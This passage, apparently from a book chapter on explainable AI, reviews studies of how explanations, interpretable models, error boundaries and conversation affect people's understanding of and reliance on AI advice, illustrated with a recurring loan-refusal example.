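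The people with explanations also scored higher on a test of their mental models, 15.8 points out of 24 against 10.4. Participants predicted how a similar program would sort 12 short messages and said why, and only their reasons counted toward the score. Only the group with explanations had a chart of the program's important words during the test, so part of the gap may come from reading the chart rather than from a better mental model. Both groups did badly on the effect of folder size (1.8 and 0.6 points out of 8), which the explanation had displayed throughout.

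This time, people with better mental models did tend to have more accurate programs, though the correlation was modest (ρ = 0.28). It was also calculated across both groups together, so it may exist only because the people with explanations did better on both measures. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) describes a later system with a related approach, in which users tell the learning program which features of their examples matter.

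### When the fullest explanation gets in the way

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, designed their explanations to be sound and complete, but found that completeness had a drawback. They asked 124 people with no training in AI to watch an agent play a simple war game, which it had learned by trial and error over 30,000 games. At each turn, the agent's tank had to attack one of the objects on the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends.

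One explanation, called *reward bars*, showed how many points the agent expected each move to earn from each of six sources, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The agent chose the move with the highest total. The other explanation, called *saliency maps*, highlighted the objects that most affected these estimates. To make the maps, the researchers altered one object at a time, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the estimates changed. Participants saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they first predicted the agent's target, then saw its move and any explanation. At the end, they described in writing how the agent worked.

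People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. The bars also showed that the agent still expected to lose points by hitting its own side, which it had sometimes done when moving at random during training but no longer did. Only eight people noticed this flaw, and all of them had seen the bars.

At three of the 14 decisions, however, people with both explanations predicted the agent's choice least accurately of the four groups, and people with neither predicted it most accurately. In one of these cases, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant without explanations predicted this and gave the right reason. A participant with both explanations picked the wrong target after trying to combine the agent's own health, who was a friend or an enemy, and a supposed preference for healthy enemies. Explanations helped elsewhere.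 When an enemy tank was threatening a friendly city, most people expected the agent to deal with it, and most of the few who correctly predicted that the agent would ignore it had seen the bars. No group's predictions clearly improved over the session.

People who saw both explanations also felt more time pressure than the separate effects of the bars and the maps would predict. The design may have added to this, because this group had four rows of maps to look at while the maps-only group had one, and most decisions had an eight-minute limit. A loan officer with a queue of applications also works under a time limit. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people call up explanations when they need them, since at four of the 14 decisions at least three-quarters of the people without any explanation predicted the move correctly.

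### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read, rather than depend on separate explanations of complex ones. Her main argument was that an explanation completely faithful to a complex model would be equivalent to it, so a lender could use the explanation itself to make the decisions. Any less faithful explanation is wrong about some cases. If it agrees with the model on 90% of applicants, it is wrong about one in ten, and a loan officer can't tell whether a particular applicant is one of them.

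Many developers accept that risk because they expect a simple model to be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data with meaningful columns, such as loan records. In one of her examples, three if-then rules based on a defendant's age, sex and number of previous offences predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts have used. The case is harder to make for images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. However, the model behind Ines's refusal can be described in a paragraph, and Rudin would have lenders use models like that.

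A readable model might also be expected to help the person using it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the main comparisons everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some people also saw the formula behind the predictions, in a version with either two inputs or eight, while for others it stayed hidden. The two-input formula was

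price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model prices a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and one bathroom at $816,000. With three bathrooms, the price rises to $1,516,000, although few buyers would pay $700,000 more for two spare bathrooms. The researchers included the three-bathroom apartment to see whether people would correct the model.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so by that measure they had the best mental models. On ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people given a hidden eight-input model, even though following it more closely would have made them more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed *closer* to the inflated price than people who could not. The same happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750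 new participants and all prices cut to a tenth. Seeing the formula made no significant difference in either experiment to how far people departed from the model's price for a less peculiar apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the harm from seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, some people saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula made no significant difference for them, but among people who didn't get the message, those who could see the formula did worse, as before. The visible eight-input formula was the most complete explanation, and in the first two experiments the people who saw it were the worst at predicting what the model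 would do.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues still see good reasons to use simple models. By reading their own model, they could tell from the large sum it added for each bathroom which apartments it would overprice. An auditor could do the same before a bank adopted a model, and a policymaker could check that a model for court decisions did not use race. People may also be more willing to adopt a model they can read.

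The experiments also did not test Rudin's main argument, which compares a simple model with a complex one whose explanation may be false. They compared showing a simple model with hiding it. The participants were members of the public paid flat fees of $1 to $2.50, whereas a loan officer who used the same formula every day might learn where it fails. But the results count against the idea that someone who can read a model will notice when its answer is absurd. To reduce the risk, the researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until they ask to see it. They had some evidence for the first two suggestions but did not test the third.

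## A decision game: learning when the system is wrong

People who could read a pricing formula still followed it when its prices were absurd, so knowing how a model works does not by itself teach a person when to distrust it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn when to distrust an AI whose workings they never see, with a game in which players could earn money only by finding out where an AI adviser went wrong.

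In the game, objects of various shapes, sizes and colours pass along an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a Compute button, which supplies the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting correct advice pays 4 cents and accepting wrong advice costs 16 cents, to imitate high-stakes decisions, where a mistake does more harm than a success does good. The player learns the result at once. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so nobody could judge an object by looking at it.

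### The error boundary

Bansal and colleagues write the error boundary as a function *f*, which is true for an input *x* if the model's output *h(x)* is correct and false otherwise. The player's mental model is another function, *m*, which is true for an input if the player trusts the AI on it. The player earns more the more closely *m* matches *f*.

A model's decision boundary is where its answer changes, while its error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. The model that turned down Ines has its decision boundary at a predicted risk of 25%, but it may misjudge applicants on both sides of that line.

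To see how much a good mental model helps, suppose 100 objects go past and Marvin is wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Twenty of the objects are small circles, half red and half blue. Another 20 are small but not circles, and 60 are large.

| What the player does | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 80 | 20 | $0.00 |
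| Always presses Compute | 0 | 0 | $0.00 |
| Presses Compute for small red circles | 80 | 10 | $1.60 |
| Presses Compute for all small objects | 60 | 0 | $2.40 |
| Presses Compute for all small circles | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |

An adviser that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing to a player who always accepts its advice, because over 100 rounds the 80 gains of 4 cents cancel the 20 losses of 16 cents. More generally, accepting advice that is right with probability *p* earns an average of 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents per round, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. Over the same 100 rounds, the adviser is worth $3.20 to a player who knows its error boundary.

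The researchers traced how one player learned this boundary. After losing money on a small red circle, she started to override Marvin on small red circles, but she kept accepting its advice about small blue ones and lost more money. She learned to override those too, then made a mistake on another small red circle. After that, she treated all small circles alike, whatever their colour. She made most of her mistakes in about the first 45 rounds.

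Two properties of an error boundary made it easier to learn, one of which was simplicity. Players earned more when describing Marvin's errors took one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it took two, such as red squares and small circles. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider.

The other was consistency. In some versions, Marvin erred on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the description and never on any others, and the share of players who made the best choice still rose over time. In another version, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, and the share stayed close to half. The payoffs may explain why. Outside the boundary, Marvin's advice was right 85% of the time, so accepting it earned an average of only 1 cent instead of 4. Even a player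 who had worked out the boundary perfectly lost money on about one in seven acceptances, and each loss looked like evidence that the player had the boundary wrong.

The game made learning easier than it is in most jobs. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Real error boundaries are also rarely consistent, partly because two applicants can look identical on paper and only one of them later loses her job. Each version of the game had 25 players, recruited online. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to screen out people who were not trying, so the results describe the better players. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, propose that people learn where they and an AI complement each other from feedback on performance, but they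 have not tested this theory. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes a shortcut, in which developers find out how the AI performs on particular groups of cases and tell users directly.

### When a better version makes things worse

When developers retrain a model, the new version can fail in different cases from the old one. In a companion study, Bansal's team found that replacing an AI with a more accurate version could lower the joint performance of the person and the AI. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of that study, explains that over many interactions users form expectations about what the AI can do, and an update can make those expectations wrong.

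The player who has learned to press Compute for small circles earns $3.20 per 100 objects. Suppose an update raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. If the new version still errs only on small circles, but on 15 of them instead of 20, she still earns $3.20. If it instead gets every small circle right but errs on 15 large red squares, she still presses Compute for the small circles, which is now unnecessary, and accepts the advice on the other 80 objects. Sixty-five of those recommendations are right and 15 are wrong, so she earns $2.60 − $2.40 = $0.20.

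The researchers measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

The compatibility score is 80/80 = 100% for the first update and 65/80 = 81% for the second. Both updates have the same accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the first. Bansal and colleagues recommend training a new version with an added penalty for errors on cases where users had learned to trust the old one. The formula, however, counts every new error equally, including errors on cases where nobody relied on the old version.

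A more accurate AI can also make people careless. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

### Do explanations help the pair beat either partner?

Marvin never explained its advice, and a good explanation might have helped people find the error boundary sooner. Several studies had reported that people decide better when an AI explains itself. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in nearly all of these studies the AI was much better at the task than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with that AI would have raised their scores, and letting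 the AI decide alone would have raised accuracy further.

The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. There were 1,626 participants, about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence in it, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

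| Beer reviews | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw its reasons for that answer | 88% |

People helped by the AI did better on all three tasks than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance on any of them. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could spot those mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

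The researchers also tried two changes to the explanations. One version showed the case for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. In the other version, a person chose which passages to highlight. For beer reviews, 53% of participants rated these explanations useful, against 38% for the AI's own, but the participants who saw them didn't make more correct decisions.

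The confidence score may have left explanations with little to add. The AI was wrong about one of the 25 beer reviews on which it was most confident, and about seven of the other 25. A rule such as "check whenever confidence is below 89%" is a simple error boundary, though not a fully consistent one. Some participants worked out such rules, and one wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." These rules miss the errors an AI makes with high confidence.

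How much the AI's advice helped also depended on whether the AI succeeded where people struggled. This happened often on beer reviews and logic questions but less often on book reviews, where the gain over working alone was only 2.2%. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a mathematical study of the limits of joint performance, describes partners as sharing blind spots when they make mistakes on the same cases. Neither can then correct the other, however well each understands the other's limits.

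### What the pooled results show

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments by converting them to a common unit. The meta-analyses below express the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread.

The newest, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is a continually updated review in which AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers on people working with generative AI (which produces text, images or code). People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and only a minority had measured the AI alone.

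People working with AI outperformed people working alone by a wider margin in experiments where the AI explained itself. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that experiments with and without explanations also differed in other ways. They also found larger gains where the AI was better than the people at the task, and in such experiments an explanation can raise scores just by making people follow the AI more often. Pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI did separate parts of a task.

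The same researchers had reached a similar result in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI. In 106 experiments, human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better partner by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recounts that the outcome depended heavily on which partner was better. Where the person was better, the pair beat the person by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. Someone good at a task is probably also good at spotting bad advice about it. If so, people will find it harder to improve on an AI's decisions as it overtakes them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses in the 2024 analysis came in decision tasks, while pairs gained in content creation, and that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect.

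Neither analysis isolates what an explanation adds to advice. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) did so in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, using 11 results covering 999 observations. People who received explanations with the AI's advice scored 0.07 standard deviations higher than people who received only the advice, a difference well within the range of chance (95% interval −0.15 to 0.30). From the spread of the results, the researchers estimated that the true effect in another study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations may help considerably in some settings and do harm in others.

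### Explanations that let people check the answer

One possible reason for this variation is that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer, as Fok and Weld argue (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023).

The main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through, and the user can confirm this only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the user can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. The user then keeps the AI's correct answers and works only on the mazes it got wrong, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is the weaker solver. Many problems in computer science are similarly slow to solve but quick to check once someone supplies a solution. A failed check shows only that the AI's route is invalid, because the maze may have another way through.

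Whether a reader can use an explanation to check an AI's answer depends on the question as well as the explanation's format. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. But if the AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer later calls the film terrible.

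Feature importance has the same weakness. Ines's explanation attributes eight points of her predicted risk to her income, but this does not help the loan officer tell whether she will repay. Nothing could fully verify that, because it depends partly on events that have not happened yet. An explanation can sometimes expose a blatant error, such as by showing that an AI based a diagnosis of lung cancer on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect such cases to be rare, because an AI can be wrong for plausible reasons. It can also be right for bad reasons, so a user who rejects an answer because of its explanation may discard a correct one.

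They argue that faithfulness therefore matters less than checkability for a single decision. If an AI found a route through the maze by some obscure calculation and drew the line afterwards, the line would still prove that the route works. They accept that faithful explanations may help people build a better mental model over time, and that developers and auditors need them.

In support, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. By their classification, the explanations in five of these let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, explanations brought no clear benefit of that kind. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. One of the five, a quiz study, is also open to dispute, because Bansal and Weld's earlier review listed it as a case where the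 AI alone outperformed the pair.

Fok and Weld also object to a common way of judging reliance, which counts it as appropriate if the advice turns out to be right. The two ratios in the example of Officers A and B are based on this approach. If an AI gives the same advice for two loan applicants with identical records, and one repays while the other defaults, following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although the officer had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the AI was *likely* to do better than the person on that case. Experienced photographers apply this standard when they leave the camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. To rely on a system in this way, a person needs a good idea of its error boundary.

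### The cost of checking

Even when an explanation lets people check an AI's answer, they may not make the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of working it out themselves and the risk of accepting it unchecked. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

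The first study varied the size of the maze. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the route highlighted. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced this over-reliance. A small maze takes little effort to solve, so the highlighted route saves much less effort there than on a large maze.

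The second study gave the same route as a written list of steps, such as "left, up, right". The list contained everything needed to check the answer, but the reader had to follow each step on the maze. People with the list accepted more wrong answers than people with the highlighted route, and about as many as people with no explanation. In the third study, the highlighted line turned blue after it went through a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers.

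In the fourth study, each of 114 people solved some mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. Over-reliance therefore seems to be partly a choice about effort, and higher stakes may lead people to check more. Participants in the fifth study valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to follow or the mazes were harder.

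These results may not carry over to decisions about loans or patients, because anyone can confirm the answer to a maze. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong route. Real explanations may look equally convincing for right and wrong answers, and then people can't use them to spot errors.

### Guessing where a language model will fail

Learning an error boundary is harder still with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on vast amounts of text that can attempt almost any written question, because questions can vary in far more ways than Marvin's objects, which had only a few visible features. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' accuracy varied widely even between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset, so a developer has to test a model on the specific task it will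 be used for.

Users still have to generalise from what they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people do this, across 79 tasks. People saw what a model got right or wrong and judged where else it would succeed. Their judgements were consistent enough for software to predict, but often didn't match the models' performance. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. A stronger model's successes can make people trust it on questions that seem similar or easier, some of which it gets wrong, while a weak model's visible failures may keep them from using it for anything important.

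The models of 2026 are far better than GPT-4 and make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder for people to anticipate. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people answered 71% of everyday reasoning questions correctly, while two leading models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, answered 90% and 87% correctly. Those two models' answers also resembled people's less closely than some other models' answers did, so a person's sense of what is difficult was a weaker guide to where these models would fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used models' internal activity just before they answered mathematics and programming questions to predict whether they would succeed. The difficulty reflected in this activity differed systematically from human judgements of difficulty.

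Human judgement is a better guide to model errors in some areas. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well models predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models did worse on experiments that people rated as harder or less feasible to predict, while the models' own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Experiments with surprising results may be hard for people and models alike.

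Users might ask a model whether it can do a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had Llama, GPT and Claude models estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although newer Claude models tended to overestimate it less. A model's answers on individual cases can be more informative than its estimate of its own skill. In *Predicting Language Models' Success*, the models were more accurate on cases where they gave a more extreme risk score, even though the scores were often too high or too low overall. A loan officer who knew this could look more closely at applicants with middling scores, much as some participants in the review experiments checked the AI's answer only when its confidence was low.

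## Conversations with a human expert about a model

In the experiments on reliance, people who found an explanation confusing had nobody to ask. Yet the psychologist Denis Hilton had argued in 1990 that explaining something is a form of conversation. In his view, a good explanation follows the same rules as other talk, so it should be true, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the listener needs. Moore and Swartout made a similar argument about expert systems at about that time.

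### Why this rather than that

Miller (2017) brought this argument to XAI in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, after surveying more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thought most XAI researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, although experts on a model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the general question as "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is what the person expected. If Ines asks why the lender refused her, she may mean "rather than approving me", "rather than offering me a smaller loan" or "rather than refusing my brother". Each question has a different answer, and people often leave Q unsaid, so the explainer has to guess it or ask. Once Q is clear, the answer can be short, because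 the explainer only has to give the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the outcome. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubted that explanations must take this form and thought that older theories could handle contrasts anyway.

The explainer also has to choose among causes. A faulty seal and the oxygen in the air both contributed to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. The seal is the better explanation, even though oxygen's role is more certain, because everybody knows that air contains oxygen. The best cause to mention therefore depends on what the listener knows, and someone writing an explanation for print has to assume that every reader knows the same things.

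Explainers can guess wrong about this, so they need to check. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the philosopher Douglas Walton added an "examination dialogue" to the explanation to test whether it had succeeded. They found Walton's account too idealised and built their own from 398 real dialogues, including press interviews, chatbot transcripts and Supreme Court hearings. People in these dialogues often repeated the cycle of question and answer several times, and interrupted the explanation to argue when the listener disputed a claim.

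Suppose Ines receives a letter attributing eight points of her predicted risk to her income, seven to her missed payment and four to her repayments. She phones an analyst who knows the model and asks why her brother got a loan, when he has the same repayments and also missed a payment. The analyst asks what her brother earns, learns that it is €2,600, and calculates that his predicted risk is 25%, six points below hers. The analyst leaves out everything the siblings have in common and explains that Ines's lower income adds two of those points directly. The other four arise because the model adds more risk for a missed payment when the applicant earns less than €2,500.

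Ines says she understands, and adds that she has since made the missed payment, so the seven points should now come off. The analyst can tell from this that she has misread the letter in two ways. The model counts any payment missed in the past year, even if the borrower made it later, so the model's prediction for her will not change until the year is up. It will then fall by nine points, not seven, because the letter attributed part of the missed payment's effect to her income. The lender could have put both facts in the letter, but only if it had known that Ines needed them.

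### What practitioners asked for

People who work with explanations say they want this kind of conversation. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 of them for half an hour each for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022). Fourteen were doctors who also did research with diagnostic models, and twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used SHAP and LIME, another feature-importance method. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, but none understood the inner workings of any other method.

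When the interviewers asked what else explanations should offer, 24 of the 26 interviewees suggested some form of dialogue without being prompted. One of the other two wanted it when asked directly. Many imagined questioning a model as they would a colleague about a diagnosis. They wanted to ask in ordinary language instead of writing code, and 23 wanted the system to remember what they had already asked. Seventeen wanted it to choose the method of explanation for them.

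Almost as many, 24, disliked having no way to tell whether an explanation was accurate. "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" one said. Asking more questions would not solve this by itself, since the answers could also be wrong.

The interviewees described what they wanted, but nobody in the study tried a conversational system, and Lakkaraju and colleagues did not measure whether one would improve anyone's understanding or decisions. The interviewees were also researchers who already used explanation software, so a loan officer or a patient may want something different.

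### Fifteen minutes with an expert

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested whether a conversation helps. They recruited 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore, none of whom had taken part in XAI research. Participants saw photographs that three neural networks had classified, along with pictures showing which parts of each photograph had influenced each network. Some participants saw pictures made with LIME, which alters parts of a photograph to find those that affect the prediction, then outlines them. Others saw pictures made with Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activity to overlay a heatmap on the photograph.

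The three networks' accuracy on a standard set of images was 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%, but all three gave the same answers on the five photographs in the test. Participants had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new photographs, and they could judge only by the differences between the explanations. For a photograph of a Siamese cat, for example, the best network relied on the cat's head and body, while another also relied on the background. A network that relies on the background may fail when the cat is somewhere else.

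This task isolates understanding better than most experiments on AI advice, where people can score higher just by agreeing with the AI more often. Here all three networks agreed, so a participant who trusted their answers completely still had only a one-in-three chance of guessing which was best.

After taking the test once, half the participants discussed a different photograph and its explanation in an online chat. They believed they were talking to a program, but an expert was typing the replies, a setup researchers call a Wizard of Oz experiment. The conversations lasted 15 minutes on average, and the other participants spent 15 minutes reading the same kind of explanation on their own. Everyone then took the test again.

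| Explanation and activity | Correct choices, before and after | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Trust in the explanations (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.15 → 4.92 |
| LIME, reading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.40 → 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

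Conversation raised the share of correct choices by 15 percentage points for LIME and 10 for Grad-CAM, while reading made little difference. People who only read also found the explanations slightly less useful afterward.

Perceived understanding did not closely match objective understanding. Before the conversations, people with Grad-CAM chose the correct network about twice as often as people with LIME, yet the two groups rated their understanding about the same. After talking to the expert, people with LIME rated their understanding at 5.30 out of 7, but they still picked the wrong network almost half the time.

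The participants' 397 questions help explain why rereading was not enough. About two-thirds concerned basic ideas in machine learning, what an explanation method is, or how it works. Some people thought the networks used LIME to classify the photographs, but LIME is a separate method for explaining the networks' classifications. Several took "heatmap" literally and thought the network measured the temperature of objects. One asked how it could do so from a photograph, and another asked whether it needed a heat sensor. The experts had often failed to anticipate such questions. Only 16 questions were about how to read the explanatory pictures, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the pictures were easy to understand. However, the confusion about heat suggests that people may not ask about something they wrongly think they understand.

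It is unclear how much of the gain came from being able to ask questions. The experts supplied information that the readers never received, such as what a neural network is and what the colours mean. A well-written introduction might have provided some of this information, and a single sentence could prevent the heat-sensor mistake now that the researchers know about it. A fairer comparison would give the readers a tutorial or a transcript of somebody else's conversation.

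The researchers also picked photographs for which the best network had the most sensible-looking explanations. This made the test fair because the explanations contained the answer, but explanations in real use may not. A person who learned to prefer whichever network highlights the animal would do well in this test but could go wrong with a network whose highlights look sensible but don't reflect how it works. One participant asked how anyone could be sure that the explanation followed the same logic as the network. Conversation also increased trust in the explanations, but the study did not examine whether that trust was justified.

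### How people explain their judgements

A program meant to replace the expert needs an account of what good explainers do. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Gothenburg, draws one from two small collections of dialogues. The first contains 12 excerpts in which doctors explain their judgements to patients or colleagues, mostly from real conversations, with two from a textbook. The second comes from an experiment in which 74 people rated ten pieces of music and a statistical model estimated their personalities from the ratings. Participants then chatted in pairs. One person in each pair could see the other's results, with charts of how the model had reached them, and had to explain the results.

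Explainers usually left a premise unstated. A doctor who wanted to X-ray a patient's lungs explained that the patient's blood oxygen was "a bit lower than one would expect". The patient had to infer the general rule that low oxygen can be a sign of a lung problem, and the word "lower" was a clue. Doctors talking to each other could give just a number, such as a blood pressure of 177, because a colleague would know it was high.

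Some explanations skipped a step in the reasoning. The low oxygen suggested a possible lung problem, which was the reason for the X-ray, but the doctor's first answer linked the X-ray only to the oxygen. The patient brought out the missing step by asking whether the reading could mean poor lung function. In one of the textbook dialogues, the patient follows the reasoning in the other direction. The doctor reports cellular changes, and the patient has to ask two more questions to learn that they mean a tumour and that the tumour is cancer.

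People also corrected false assumptions in each other's questions. One participant in the music experiment asked why they were neurotic, and their partner pointed out that the score was minus 1.2, so they weren't. Another asked whether a slight dislike of death metal had affected the results. The partner replied that the charts showed only what the ratings added up to, not the effect of each track, which the participant said made things a lot clearer. Saying that an explanation doesn't answer a question can improve the asker's mental model by clarifying what information the explanation contains.

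Human explainers sometimes gave reasons that the model had not used. One attributed a partner's slightly negative neuroticism score to their opinion of death metal, although the model did not use musical genres. The same person explained the partner's high openness score by listing traits such as imagination and creativity, which came from a description of openness and which the model had not assessed. The partner could not see the charts, so they had little chance of telling these invented reasons from real ones.

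Only nine of the 35 chats touched on how the model had reached its estimates, although Berman had told the people receiving the results to try to find out. Patients in the medical excerpts seldom asked for reasons either, and doctors mostly gave them without being asked. The samples are small, but they suggest that a system that explains itself only when asked may explain very little.

### Explanations that people complete correctly

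Leaving out a premise keeps an explanation short, but the listener may fill in the wrong one. Berman imagines a bank that adds up the digits of an applicant's annual income and grants the loan if the sum is even. Someone who earns €31,000 gets a loan, because 3 + 1 = 4, and someone who earns €90,000 does not. The bank tells both that it based its decision on their income. This is true, but the first will probably conclude that their income was high enough and the second that theirs was too low, and both will be wrong.

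To avoid this problem, Berman uses generalised linear models, a family of simple statistical models often used in medicine. A model of this kind multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a prediction, such as a probability. Berman's method compares each patient with an average patient who has the same diagnosis, and calculates

contribution = weight × (patient's value − average value)

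Suppose a model predicts whether patients will be satisfied with back surgery, and it assigns a weight of −0.1 to back pain, rated from 0 to 10. The average patient reports a 6. A patient who reports a 4 gets a contribution of −0.1 × (4 − 6) = +0.2, which raises the predicted chance of satisfaction. The program then lists "relatively mild back pain" among the reasons for the higher prediction.

A reader will naturally infer that the model associates milder pain with a better result, and Berman proves that this inference is correct. The patient's pain is below average, so the contribution can be positive only if the weight is negative. A negative weight means that less pain raises the prediction for every patient. The inference may not hold for more complex models. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, mild pain might raise the prediction for one patient and lower it for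 another.

The wording also depends on the comparison. Compared with an ideal surgery candidate, whose pain level is 1, the same patient has relatively *severe* pain, and the contribution becomes −0.1 × (4 − 1) = −0.3. A reader who doesn't know which comparison the program used could think the two phrases contradict each other.

The guarantee covers what the model does, not whether its predictions are right. In pairs where one patient turned out to be satisfied with surgery and the other did not, Berman's models gave the satisfied patient the higher probability of satisfaction only about two-thirds of the time.

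Berman added these explanations to a prototype of a tool that Swedish spine clinics use when doctors and patients discuss surgery. Four orthopaedic surgeons, one of them a collaborator on the research, tried it. Berman asked them to imagine a patient asking why the computer gave its estimate. One surgeon answered that the patient's 76% chance of being satisfied was below average because of long-standing back pain, other illnesses and age. This answer agreed with what the tool displayed, and therefore with how the model worked.

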